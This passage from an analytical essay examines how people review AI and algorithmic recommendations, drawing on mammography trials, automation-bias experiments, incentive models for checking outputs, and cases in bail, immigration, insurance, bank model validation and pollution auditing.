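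Finding more cancers at screening is a clearer benefit if fewer appear afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore reported the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the study's aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

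ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported this as a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, so they are weak grounds for a claim about aggressive disease.

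The evidence that sensitivity improved is firmer. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The improvement therefore came mostly from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, and less from the fall of 0.21 per 1,000 in interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of its 95% confidence interval, that fall would be 0.70 per 1,000, half the increase in cancers found at screening (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

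Many of the extra cancers would thus not have been found before the next screening. Finding them gives some women an earlier diagnosis, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, so the extra cases were not mainly the mildest kind. However, as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

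In MASAI, most women in the AI group had one reader, who could see the AI's score, and the group did at least as well as women with two independent readers. This makes it hard to argue that showing radiologists the AI's output must spoil their judgement. We can't tell whether the AI's marks on the images helped, because the trial did not test using the AI to sort the images without also marking them. Radiologists might have found as many cancers, or more, if they had read each image before seeing the score.

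### Planted errors and unusual caseloads

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), a smaller experiment, found that wrong suggestions often misled radiologists. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

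These percentages compare different mammograms, so they do not show how many of the second group the radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to rate, the true effect could be smaller than the 60-point fall among inexperienced readers. But experienced readers did much better than inexperienced ones on those mammograms and about equally well on the others, which suggests that experience partly protected them from bad advice.

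The experiment appears to contradict ScreenTrustCAD, where radiologists at the meeting dismissed 95% of the images that only the AI had flagged. The results may differ because the radiologists at that meeting knew that two colleagues had independently found nothing, while each radiologist in the experiment had only the suggestion and the images. Separate first readings may therefore protect against a system's false alarms even when the people who make the final decision can see its output.

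Sorting also changes the mix of cases radiologists see, a problem that Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand examined in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024). They collected 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. In ScreenTrustCAD, by contrast, screening found cancer in about one woman in 200. Three radiologists double-read all 758 mammograms and held consensus discussions, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with the AI's scores and marks in view.

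| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The study radiologists caught many more cancers than the original readers, but raised many more false alarms. Nobody had told them how common cancer was in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed and unintentionally became more inclined to flag images. The original readers were also different people and knew about any symptoms and earlier biopsies, which may also have contributed.

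Such a shift would make the calculations for the tie-break scheme and the division of chest X-rays less reliable, because both assumed that people judge selected cases as they would any others. A hospital that sent radiologists only high-risk mammograms might find more cancers among those women, but could also recall more healthy women than planned.

When the radiologists saw the AI's output, their judgments moved back towards its standard. They changed 168 readings from suspicious to normal and 6 from normal to suspicious, and about a third of the 168 changes were wrong. After the consensus discussions, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it. False alarms fell from 124 to 53.

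Some of the harm came from using the AI's output on an unusual set of cases, in which half the women had cancer. The researchers used a threshold set for ordinary screening, at which the AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women. At those rates, if one woman in 200 has cancer, a woman whose mammogram the AI clears has about a 1 in 600 chance of having it. In this set, the chance was about 1 in 4. A radiologist who trusted the AI's normal readings as much as they deserve in ordinary screening would have trusted them far too much here.

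### Comparing the trials

The table compares the three large studies. In each pair of figures, the first is for screening with AI and the second is for ordinary double reading. MASAI's recall rates are from its interim analysis.

| | ScreenTrustCAD | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI | Separate reader in place of one radiologist | Normal tag, then an alert | Sorting and marks |
| Basis of comparison | Same women, different readers | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Random assignment |
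| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.7 / 4.5 | 6.7 / 5.7 | 6.4 / 5.0 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 28 / 29 | 37 / 38 | 22 / 20 |
| First readings by radiologists | Half as many | As many | 44% fewer |

The larger gains in PRAIM and MASAI don't show that joint reading works better than separate reading, because each study compared one use of AI with ordinary reading and none compared the uses with each other. Ordinary reading also differed between the studies. Without AI, radiologists in PRAIM recalled nearly twice as many women as those in MASAI. The three studies used products from different companies, and even versions of one product can differ. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested a newer version of the software used in MASAI and found that it gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1%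 for an older version. Using the newer version in MASAI would have changed which women had two readers.

The choice of threshold affects the results too. Dembrower and colleagues chose theirs so that the AI and one radiologist would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists on older images. A threshold chosen this way may not suit a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to recalibrate Google's system when 12 British sites ran it on current cases without letting it affect care.

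*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues, 2024) compared several arrangements using existing data, without assigning women to them. A direct test would randomly assign women to one of three arrangements, all with the same software and threshold: the AI reads separately, the radiologist sees its marks from the start, or the radiologist gets an alert after a normal reading. It would also have to follow the women whom the radiologists cleared. If an arrangement made radiologists and the AI miss the same cancers, they would rarely disagree, and the arrangement would look efficient until those cancers appeared.

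## Incentives: what disagreeing costs the evaluator

A radiologist who reads a scan and then sees a different result from the classifier has to decide whether to stand by her reading. If she overrules the classifier and is wrong, her colleagues can see that she rejected the right answer, whereas if she accepts a wrong output, part of the mistake lies with a system that the hospital chose. The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that evaluators want only to be right, but checking a recommendation also takes effort, and overriding one can bring blame.

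### When checking pays

Suppose she can either accept the classifier's output at once or check it and override it if she disagrees. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *d* the probability that checking reveals the error, and *f* the probability that checking leads her to override a correct output. Let *R* be what she gains by catching an error, including any blame she avoids, *B* the blame for a wrong override, and *c* the effort of checking. Checking is worthwhile for her only if

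*pdR* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*.

The hospital can do the same calculation with its own gains and losses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classifier is wrong on 2% of scans, and that a radiologist who checks it would catch 70% of its errors and overturn 3% of its correct outputs. Each check takes time worth $10 both to the hospital, which pays her wages, and to her, because she has other work to do. Catching an error saves the hospital $5,000 but is worth only $200 to her, because most missed errors are never traced to anyone.

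| | Hospital | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Value of catching an error | $5,000 | $200 |
| Cost of a wrong override | $200 | $100 |
| Expected gain from checking a scan | $70.00 | $2.80 |
| Expected cost, including $10 of time | $15.88 | $12.94 |

The hospital gains about $54 from each check and the radiologist loses about $10, so she accepts the output unchecked, even if she is unbiased and judges the classifier accurately. With these costs, the hospital benefits from her checking whenever the classifier is wrong on more than about 0.5% of scans, but she benefits only if it is wrong on more than about 9%.

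A more accurate classifier can therefore lead to worse decisions. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of scans, the evaluator checks its work, and 5.7% of final decisions are wrong (3% are errors she misses and 2.7% are her own wrong overrides). If the hospital buys a classifier that is wrong on only 8%, she stops checking, and 8% of final decisions are wrong.

### Recruiters with better and worse systems

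Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a formal model of this problem and tests it on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. He gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an AI system and varied the system's quality. Collins (2024) explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability and that the data came from an international test of adult skills. Dell'Acqua could therefore check their judgements against test scores.

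Recruiters with the better system judged less accurately than those with the weaker one. According to Big Think, they spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the weaker system were more critical of it and got better at using it. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. In the mammography experiment with planted errors, by contrast, experience partly protected against bad advice. Experience may help people recognise an error, but not if they have decided that checking isn't worth the effort.

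This doesn't mean employers should buy weaker systems. Collins asks in a subtitle whether it might be better for the human to be asleep. That depends on how well the better system does by itself. If it is more accurate alone than in any combination with a recruiter, making her more attentive won't improve accuracy. If she can still improve the decisions, the employer can change her reward instead of buying a weaker system. In the scan example, the radiologist would check the better classifier if catching an error were worth about $230 to her instead of $200. Then 5.2% of final decisions would be wrong, fewer than with the weaker classifier.

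### Making people answer for their decisions

Telling people that they will have to justify their work is one way to raise the reward for checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tried this in *Accountability and automation bias*, a follow-up to their experiments with students in simulated flights. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

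A smaller experiment found that accountability helped only with the less reliable aid. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared when the experimenters held students accountable. The checking rule would predict something like this, because checking an aid that is wrong 40% of the time catches twice as many errors as checking one that is wrong 20% of the time.

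Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through flight scenarios that allowed both kinds of error, and telling the pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing their results, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, whatever anyone tells them. Pilots also already answer to their employer and the regulator for their flying, so an experimenter's reminder may have added little.

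The effect of accountability also depends on whom the evaluator answers to. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) notes that accountability often increases effort and improves decisions, but can make them worse when people try to anticipate what a third party would prefer. For example, a radiologist who expects an audit of missed bleeds has a reason to examine the scan, but if she expects a manager to ask why she departed from the software, she has a reason to agree with it.

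### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether pay could make people rely less on an AI system. In their model, a person either accepts the system's answer or works out her own. She earns γ for a correct final answer, loses β for a wrong one, and bears an effort cost λ if she works it out. If the system is right with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub> and she is right with probability *P*<sub>H</sub>, she does best by accepting whenever

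*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose an evaluator earns 6p for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and avoiding the effort of working out the answer herself is worth 1p to her. If she would be right 80% of the time, she should accept any answer from the AI that is at least 63% likely to be correct. So she will sometimes follow an AI she knows is less accurate than she is.

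Holstein and colleagues add a bonus, θ, for a correct answer that she works out herself. The condition for accepting becomes

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> + (θ*P*<sub>H</sub> − λ) / (γ + β).

The effort no longer distorts her choice if the bonus θ equals λ / *P*<sub>H</sub>, which is 1.25p in this example. If the bonus is larger, she will reject answers that are more reliable than her own.

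In the experiment, 180 people from an online panel had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. They saw each image with the system's answer and one of four levels of confidence, then chose to accept the answer or solve the image themselves. If they chose to solve it, the system's answer disappeared. The researchers divided them into three groups of 60. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. The second earned 3p, plus a "static" bonus of 3p for every image they solved correctly themselves. The third earned 3p, plus a "dynamic" bonus of 6p for every image they solved correctly themselves, but only when the system's confidence was low. The maximum payment in each group was £1.80.

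| | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the system's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct, images where people outperform the system | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct, images where the system outperforms people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the system's answer, but had little effect on overall accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point gain from the dynamic bonus as highly significant, with a *t* statistic of 5.04. But the difference is only 0.09 standard deviations, which between two groups of 60 people would ordinarily give a *t* of about 0.5, which is not significant. Their method of weighting participants seems to have inflated the effective sample size to thousands. The gain of more than seven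 points on images where people outperform the system is more promising, but at 0.25 standard deviations it could also be due to chance. The fall in acceptance is large enough that it would still be significant with 60 people per group.

The dynamic bonus also slowed people down and raised their reported mental load. Multiplying the images completed by the accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with the static one. An employer with a backlog might prefer the static bonus or none.

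The static bonus was large enough to make accepting the system's answer pointless, and it was obvious how to game it. People could choose to solve an image, then enter the answer the system had just shown them and earn twice as much for it. Even working honestly, someone who would be right 80% of the time and valued the effort at 1p could expect 3.8p after subtracting that effort, compared with 3p for accepting an answer that was certain to be right.

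Participants chose to solve an image and then gave the system's answer 45% of the time with the static bonus, 32% with the dynamic bonus and 17% with no bonus. Some of these matches must be honest, because careful work will often lead to the same correct answer. But several participants said they chose to solve images just to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the system. An employer who counted only how often staff accepted the output would have concluded that the static bonus had nearly eliminated reliance on it.

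The dynamic bonus left less room for gaming because it paid nothing extra where the system was confident. But that also gave evaluators no incentive to look for errors the system made confidently. Those errors also go unchecked when an organisation divides cases by the system's confidence. The bonus also depends on accurate confidence scores.

Higher pay can also lead people to put in more effort without making better decisions. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi varied both an adviser's competence and the money at stake. Higher stakes tended to make people take longer, with no noticeable gain in accuracy, whereas a more competent adviser did more to improve how people used advice. In the terms of the checking rule, money raised *R* and people increased *c*, but the extra time did not increase *d*, their chance of recognising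 an error. A hospital that rewards radiologists for catching errors will therefore gain little if they can't recognise those errors even with more time.

### A recommendation as cover in Kentucky

Experiments with small payments leave out most of what a professional stands to lose. For example, a judge who sets bail may be blamed in the newspapers if she releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out if she detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

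In 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Judges could still depart from the default. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the law considerably changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases. Even these changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also rose.

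Albright (2023), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the information in the risk score by comparing cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions substantially more common, beyond any effect of the score itself. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the damage a mistake would do to a judge's reputation, because if a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that she had followed the state's guidance.

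Her results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because a default can also influence people who want to save effort or who take it as a sign of what the legislature wants. If she is right, agreeing with the recommendation protected judges from blame without making them better informed. A recommendation to release reduces the blame for releasing, while a recommendation to detain would make a release that went wrong even harder to defend.

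Stevenson's finding that the effect wore off suggests that this protection was limited, or that judges risked little by departing from the default. A judge who set money bail against a lenient recommendation faced almost no risk of a visible mistake. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) had also reported that, among defendants with moderate risk scores, judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. When one kind of override carries little risk, judges can use it for good reasons, such as having information the score omits, or for bad ones.

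### Having to explain a rejection

An organisation's software can also discourage disagreement. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next action that immigration officials should consider in a case. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that officials with targets and backlogs will be tempted to approve recommendations without examining them.

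During a dispute over what it had to disclose, the Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject any they consider inappropriate (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office also said that IPIC applies written rules and is not trained on data, which would make it simpler than the classifiers in the medical studies.

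These two accounts are compatible. Managers can encourage staff to reject bad recommendations while the software makes rejecting them slower, and a target for the number of cases completed would encourage officials to accept recommendations even without a target for acceptance. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description when it ruled that the department could withhold parts of the documents, but it was not investigating how officials behave. Determining whether officials approve recommendations too readily would require the rejection rate and an independent estimate of how many recommendations are wrong. The Home Office says it checks a random sample of data from its rules every year, which could help with that estimate.

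Developers need to know why officials reject a recommendation so that they can correct the rules, but requiring an explanation gives the official extra work every time she disagrees. In the example of the scans, suppose an explanation takes another $10 of the radiologist's time. If she checked every output, she would override about 4% of them, so the requirement would cost an average of only 43 cents a scan. But when she is deciding whether to override, she faces the full $10 cost. An organisation could reduce this disincentive by also requiring explanations for a random sample of acceptances, or by letting officials choose a reason from a short list.

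A different Home Office system offers some evidence that staff report fewer errors when reporting is difficult. Helios, which lets border officers search watchlists, launched in October 2024 without an effective way to report inaccurate records. The Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have reported errors because they did not know how to, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*. The department introduced an online form in October 2025. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Some of those reports may have been a backlog from the previous year, and Helios, unlike IPIC, does not recommend decisions.

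On 18 August 2025, Privacy International asked the ICO to investigate IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* claims that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may in effect be fully automated, in breach of data protection law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was looking into the claims, and that Privacy International wanted it to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in the two tools. Privacy International had listed no outcome by May 2026.

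### A target for agreement

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American health insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, published by the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) reported that managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction.

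Such a target changes the checking rule, because an employee who departs from the prediction is penalised even when she is right. If the penalty exceeds what she gains by correcting an error, an override isn't worthwhile for her, however skilled she is. A class action filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023 alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal when the insurer denies a claim. If so, an employee who wrongly ended a patient's care would hardly ever hear about it, while her manager could see every departure from the target.

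UnitedHealth said that nH Predict is a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that it does not make coverage decisions. The company said it bases coverage on the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and called the lawsuit meritless. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

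The lawsuit also claims that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten appealed denials were overturned. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. But UnitedHealth's reply does not settle the question of incentives either, because a tool that the company's written procedures describe as only a guide can still determine most decisions if employees have to stay within 1% of it.

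### Separate judgements under the same rewards

A judge-first workflow addresses only one of these incentives to agree with the AI. The radiologist can no longer save effort by accepting the output without reading the scan, although she can still enter a hurried answer. When the output then contradicts her, she has to decide whether to change her answer, and she faces the same blame as before if she wrongly overrides the AI.

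On the earlier figures, she would disagree with about 4.3% of outputs and be right in 32% of those disagreements. Each time she stood by her reading, the hospital would gain about $1,613 on average from errors caught and lose $135 from wrong overrides. She would gain $64.50 on average and lose $67.70 in blame, so she would give way even though she had already done the reading. Having to write an explanation that cost her $10 would give her more reason to do so. The hospital would be paying for a separate reading of every scan while discouraging her from acting on the readings that could change a decision.

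Recording the evaluator's first reading can change these incentives if somebody checks the record. An auditor who finds that the evaluator reported a bleed and then withdrew the finding can hold her responsible for the change, which makes deferring to the AI riskier for her. But the auditor can also see when she stood by a wrong reading against a correct AI output. Whether the record makes her bolder or more cautious depends on which of the two her superiors follow up, and that depends partly on whom she reports to.

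Never showing her the classifier's output protects her reading better. She can't copy an answer she hasn't seen, and if someone else breaks ties, she doesn't have to defend an override. Her reading can still lose its independence if the hospital rewards her for matching the classifier, since she will try to predict its output instead of diagnosing the patient. The person who breaks the tie may also face the blame she escaped, particularly if he knows which answer was the classifier's.

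No experiment described here varied both the order of judgement and the reward. Introzzi studied stakes and the order of advice in separate experiments, and found similar accuracy and reliance whether people saw the AI's advice from the start or after judging. A direct test would have some evaluators judge first and others see the advice from the start. Half of each group would be penalised for wrong overrides, and the other half would be penalised equally for wrong acceptances. If the checking rule is right, people who judge first will record more of the AI's errors than those who see its advice from the start, but they will accept many of those errors when wrong overrides are penalised.

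## Organisational position: reviewers inside and outside the line of work

A radiologist whose head of department bought the classifier may hesitate to say it is wrong. An auditor from another organisation has less to fear, but sees fewer scans, knows the software less well and usually can't change a decision. None of the research described here gave the same AI recommendations to reviewers inside and outside the team that uses them, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from rules for checking bank models, the history of one trading loss, an experiment with pollution auditors, and field studies in a hospital.

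For a review to correct a flaw, the reviewer has to notice it and report it, and then somebody has to act. If she notices a share *n* of the flaws and reports a share *r* of those, and somebody fixes a share *x* of what she reports, then the share corrected is

*n* × *r* × *x*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider notices 60 flaws in 100, reports half of them and gets 60% of those fixed. She corrects 18. An outsider who reports 90% of what he notices, and is just as good at getting things fixed, corrects only 16 if he notices 30. Moving a reviewer outside the team may make her more willing to report a flaw, but she may then notice less or have less influence. (A full comparison would also count the correct outputs that each of them wrongly disputes.)

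### Effective challenge in banks

US bank supervisors have thought about this problem for longer than most AI regulators. Banks use statistical models to approve loans, value investments and estimate losses, and supervisors expect them to appoint validators to check whether those models work. A validator judges the model as a whole rather than each output, so her job is more like a hospital clinical safety officer's than a radiologist's.

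In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the covering letter, reproduced in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. These correspond roughly to the three terms of the formula. Competence helps a validator notice a flaw, incentives affect whether she reports it, and influence affects whether anybody fixes it. Because the terms multiply, a validator with no influence gets nothing fixed, however able and honest she is.

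The supervisors said that validators should generally be staff who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in whether it passes. But even in this text, the stricter of the two from the US, they accepted that developers and users might do some of the validation best, as long as an independent party reviewed that work and carried out further checks.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, which should come from people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. The agencies still mention conflicts of interest between the staff who develop models and those who validate them, but their section on validation no longer describes validators as having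 no stake in the result. They write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure".

The change is smaller than that phrase suggests, because under the 2011 letter validation was also judged by the quality of the review and by what the bank did about its findings. Still, the agencies now put more weight on the review itself and less on reporting lines. They say they drew on fifteen years of supervisory experience and on comments from the industry, but they don't compare banks with and without separate validation teams, so their new position is an informed opinion, as the old one was.

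SR 26-2 also has limited force. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It would cover a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not a language model that reads their files and recommends whom to reject. The agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for generative and agentic systems.

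Other supervisors still care about organisational structure. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires banks to exclude developers from assessing their own models. The developers may join once the validators have recorded their observations, mainly to help fix the problems. This resembles a judge-first workflow, because the validators commit to a view before hearing the developers' defence.

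Another proposal aims to give validators firsthand knowledge of building the model without a stake in its approval. GARP's *Model Validation Need Not Be a Blood Sport*, an opinion piece from an association of risk managers, suggests having two teams build rival models before either knows which will be the validator. The winning team's model goes into use, the losing team validates it, and the debate between them forms the core of the validation document. According to the article, the validators should be more sympathetic to the builders because they have recently faced the same difficulties. That sympathy might improve cooperation, but it could also make them too forgiving. A team that resents losing could instead be too harsh.

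### A separate review that gave way

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion, lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. The bank had a separate Model Review Group in its risk division, which the bank's annual report described as independent of the businesses it oversaw. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) used emails and interviews to reconstruct how a flawed model passed the review.

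The model estimated value at risk (VaR), which is roughly the most a portfolio should lose in a day in ordinary markets. The bank set limits on VaR to restrict how much risk its traders could take. In mid-January 2012, the Chief Investment Office exceeded its own limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The chief executive and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million.

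The traders' manager, Javier Martin-Artajo, was already preparing a more lasting remedy. He had asked Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model, to write a new one. In December, Martin-Artajo had told his superior that changes to models could provide $7 billion of a planned $13 billion cut in the office's risk-weighted assets, which help determine how much capital a bank must hold. After the limits were broken, he told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

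The reviewers noticed that Hagan's model ran on spreadsheets he filled in by hand. They considered this error-prone and asked for a plan to automate the process, but nobody set a deadline or completed the work. The reviewers did little testing against past results and did not compare the new model's figures with those of the old one. They approved the model on 30 January.

| Value at risk of the Chief Investment Office, in 2012 | Old model | New model | Limit |
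|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | $132 million | $66 million | $95 million* |
| 6 April | $192 million | $68 million | $95 million |

*The office had a temporary limit of $105 million until the end of January.

Someone at the bank had recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million to suit the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million. With the reported VaR back under the limit, the traders continued to buy. The net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. The bank abandoned the new model in May. A task force of the bank's own managers later found that calculation errors had lowered the VaR and that the Model Review Group had never tested one of the model's components.

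This review failed at every stage of the formula. The group missed some flaws and reported others, but nobody made sure that the office fixed the ones it reported. Yet the group had the formal power to refuse approval. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the traders had sped up the review and may have made the group more willing to overlook the problems it had found.

Risk managers inside the Chief Investment Office did no better, even after the bank made them formally more independent. Peter Weiland, the office's senior risk officer, at first reported to Ina Drew, who ran the office and supervised its top traders. In 2009, after regulators objected, the bank had him report directly to its chief risk officer and only indirectly to Drew. When the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked Weiland whether this had made a practical difference, he answered, "Not really."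 The task force concluded that some of the office's risk managers still felt accountable first to the office's managers, who had driven the hiring of at least some of them.

These details could support stronger separation, but people further from the traders also failed. The bank's central research team calculated a different risk measure, designed for a year of severe market stress, which showed at the end of February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. A risk manager in the Chief Investment Office dismissed the figure as "garbage". It was a worst-case estimate, not a forecast, so its closeness to the final loss is partly luck. It was still a serious warning, and nobody with the power to stop the trading acted on it. The OCC, which was outside the bank, received copies of emails about the new VaR model and asked no questions at the time.

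The case is good evidence that a separate department does not guarantee a serious challenge, but much weaker evidence that separation doesn't matter, because the traders' closeness to the model's designer and to the risk managers contributed to the failure. Investigators also chose the case because the loss was so large. Nobody knows how many bad models the same review group had stopped before 2012, or how many it would have passed if it had reported to the traders.

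In their 2026 guidance, the agencies generally expect a bank to validate a model before first using it, but accept that an urgent business need may make it necessary to start earlier. They suggest that the bank then limit the model's use or monitor the model more closely. At JPMorgan, staff agreed by email to start using the new model before the review was complete if the January tests looked all right. The traders had broken their limit, so the business need was real to them. A reviewer with little independence will find it hard to tell a manager that such a need isn't urgent.

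An outside reviewer may understand an algorithm well and still have no influence over its use. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual had set up an external advisory group but gave it no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

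### Outsiders who depend on the people they judge

Working for a separate company does not make a reviewer independent if the people she judges choose and pay her. An experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, shows this, although it did not involve AI. Industrial plants there had to commission pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe this system as largely corrupted in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher.

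The researchers tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 plants in the areas of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, they put 233 plants under the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
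- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency revisited a random sample of plants to check the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and falsely certified far fewer plants as meeting the standards. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report of a violation. This result matters most for the present question because it means the reform changed what the plants did as well as what the auditors reported.

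Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the history of a single bank, but it is evidence about the combined effect of several changes. The researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid her, how much she earned and whether anyone checked her work. An auditor might have become honest because a plant could no longer dismiss her, or because she feared that a second visit would expose a false reading. She might also have measured more carefully because the fee now covered the cost. Comparing the two years would not fully isolate the effect of the bonus, since by the second year auditors had also had time to learn that the checks were real.

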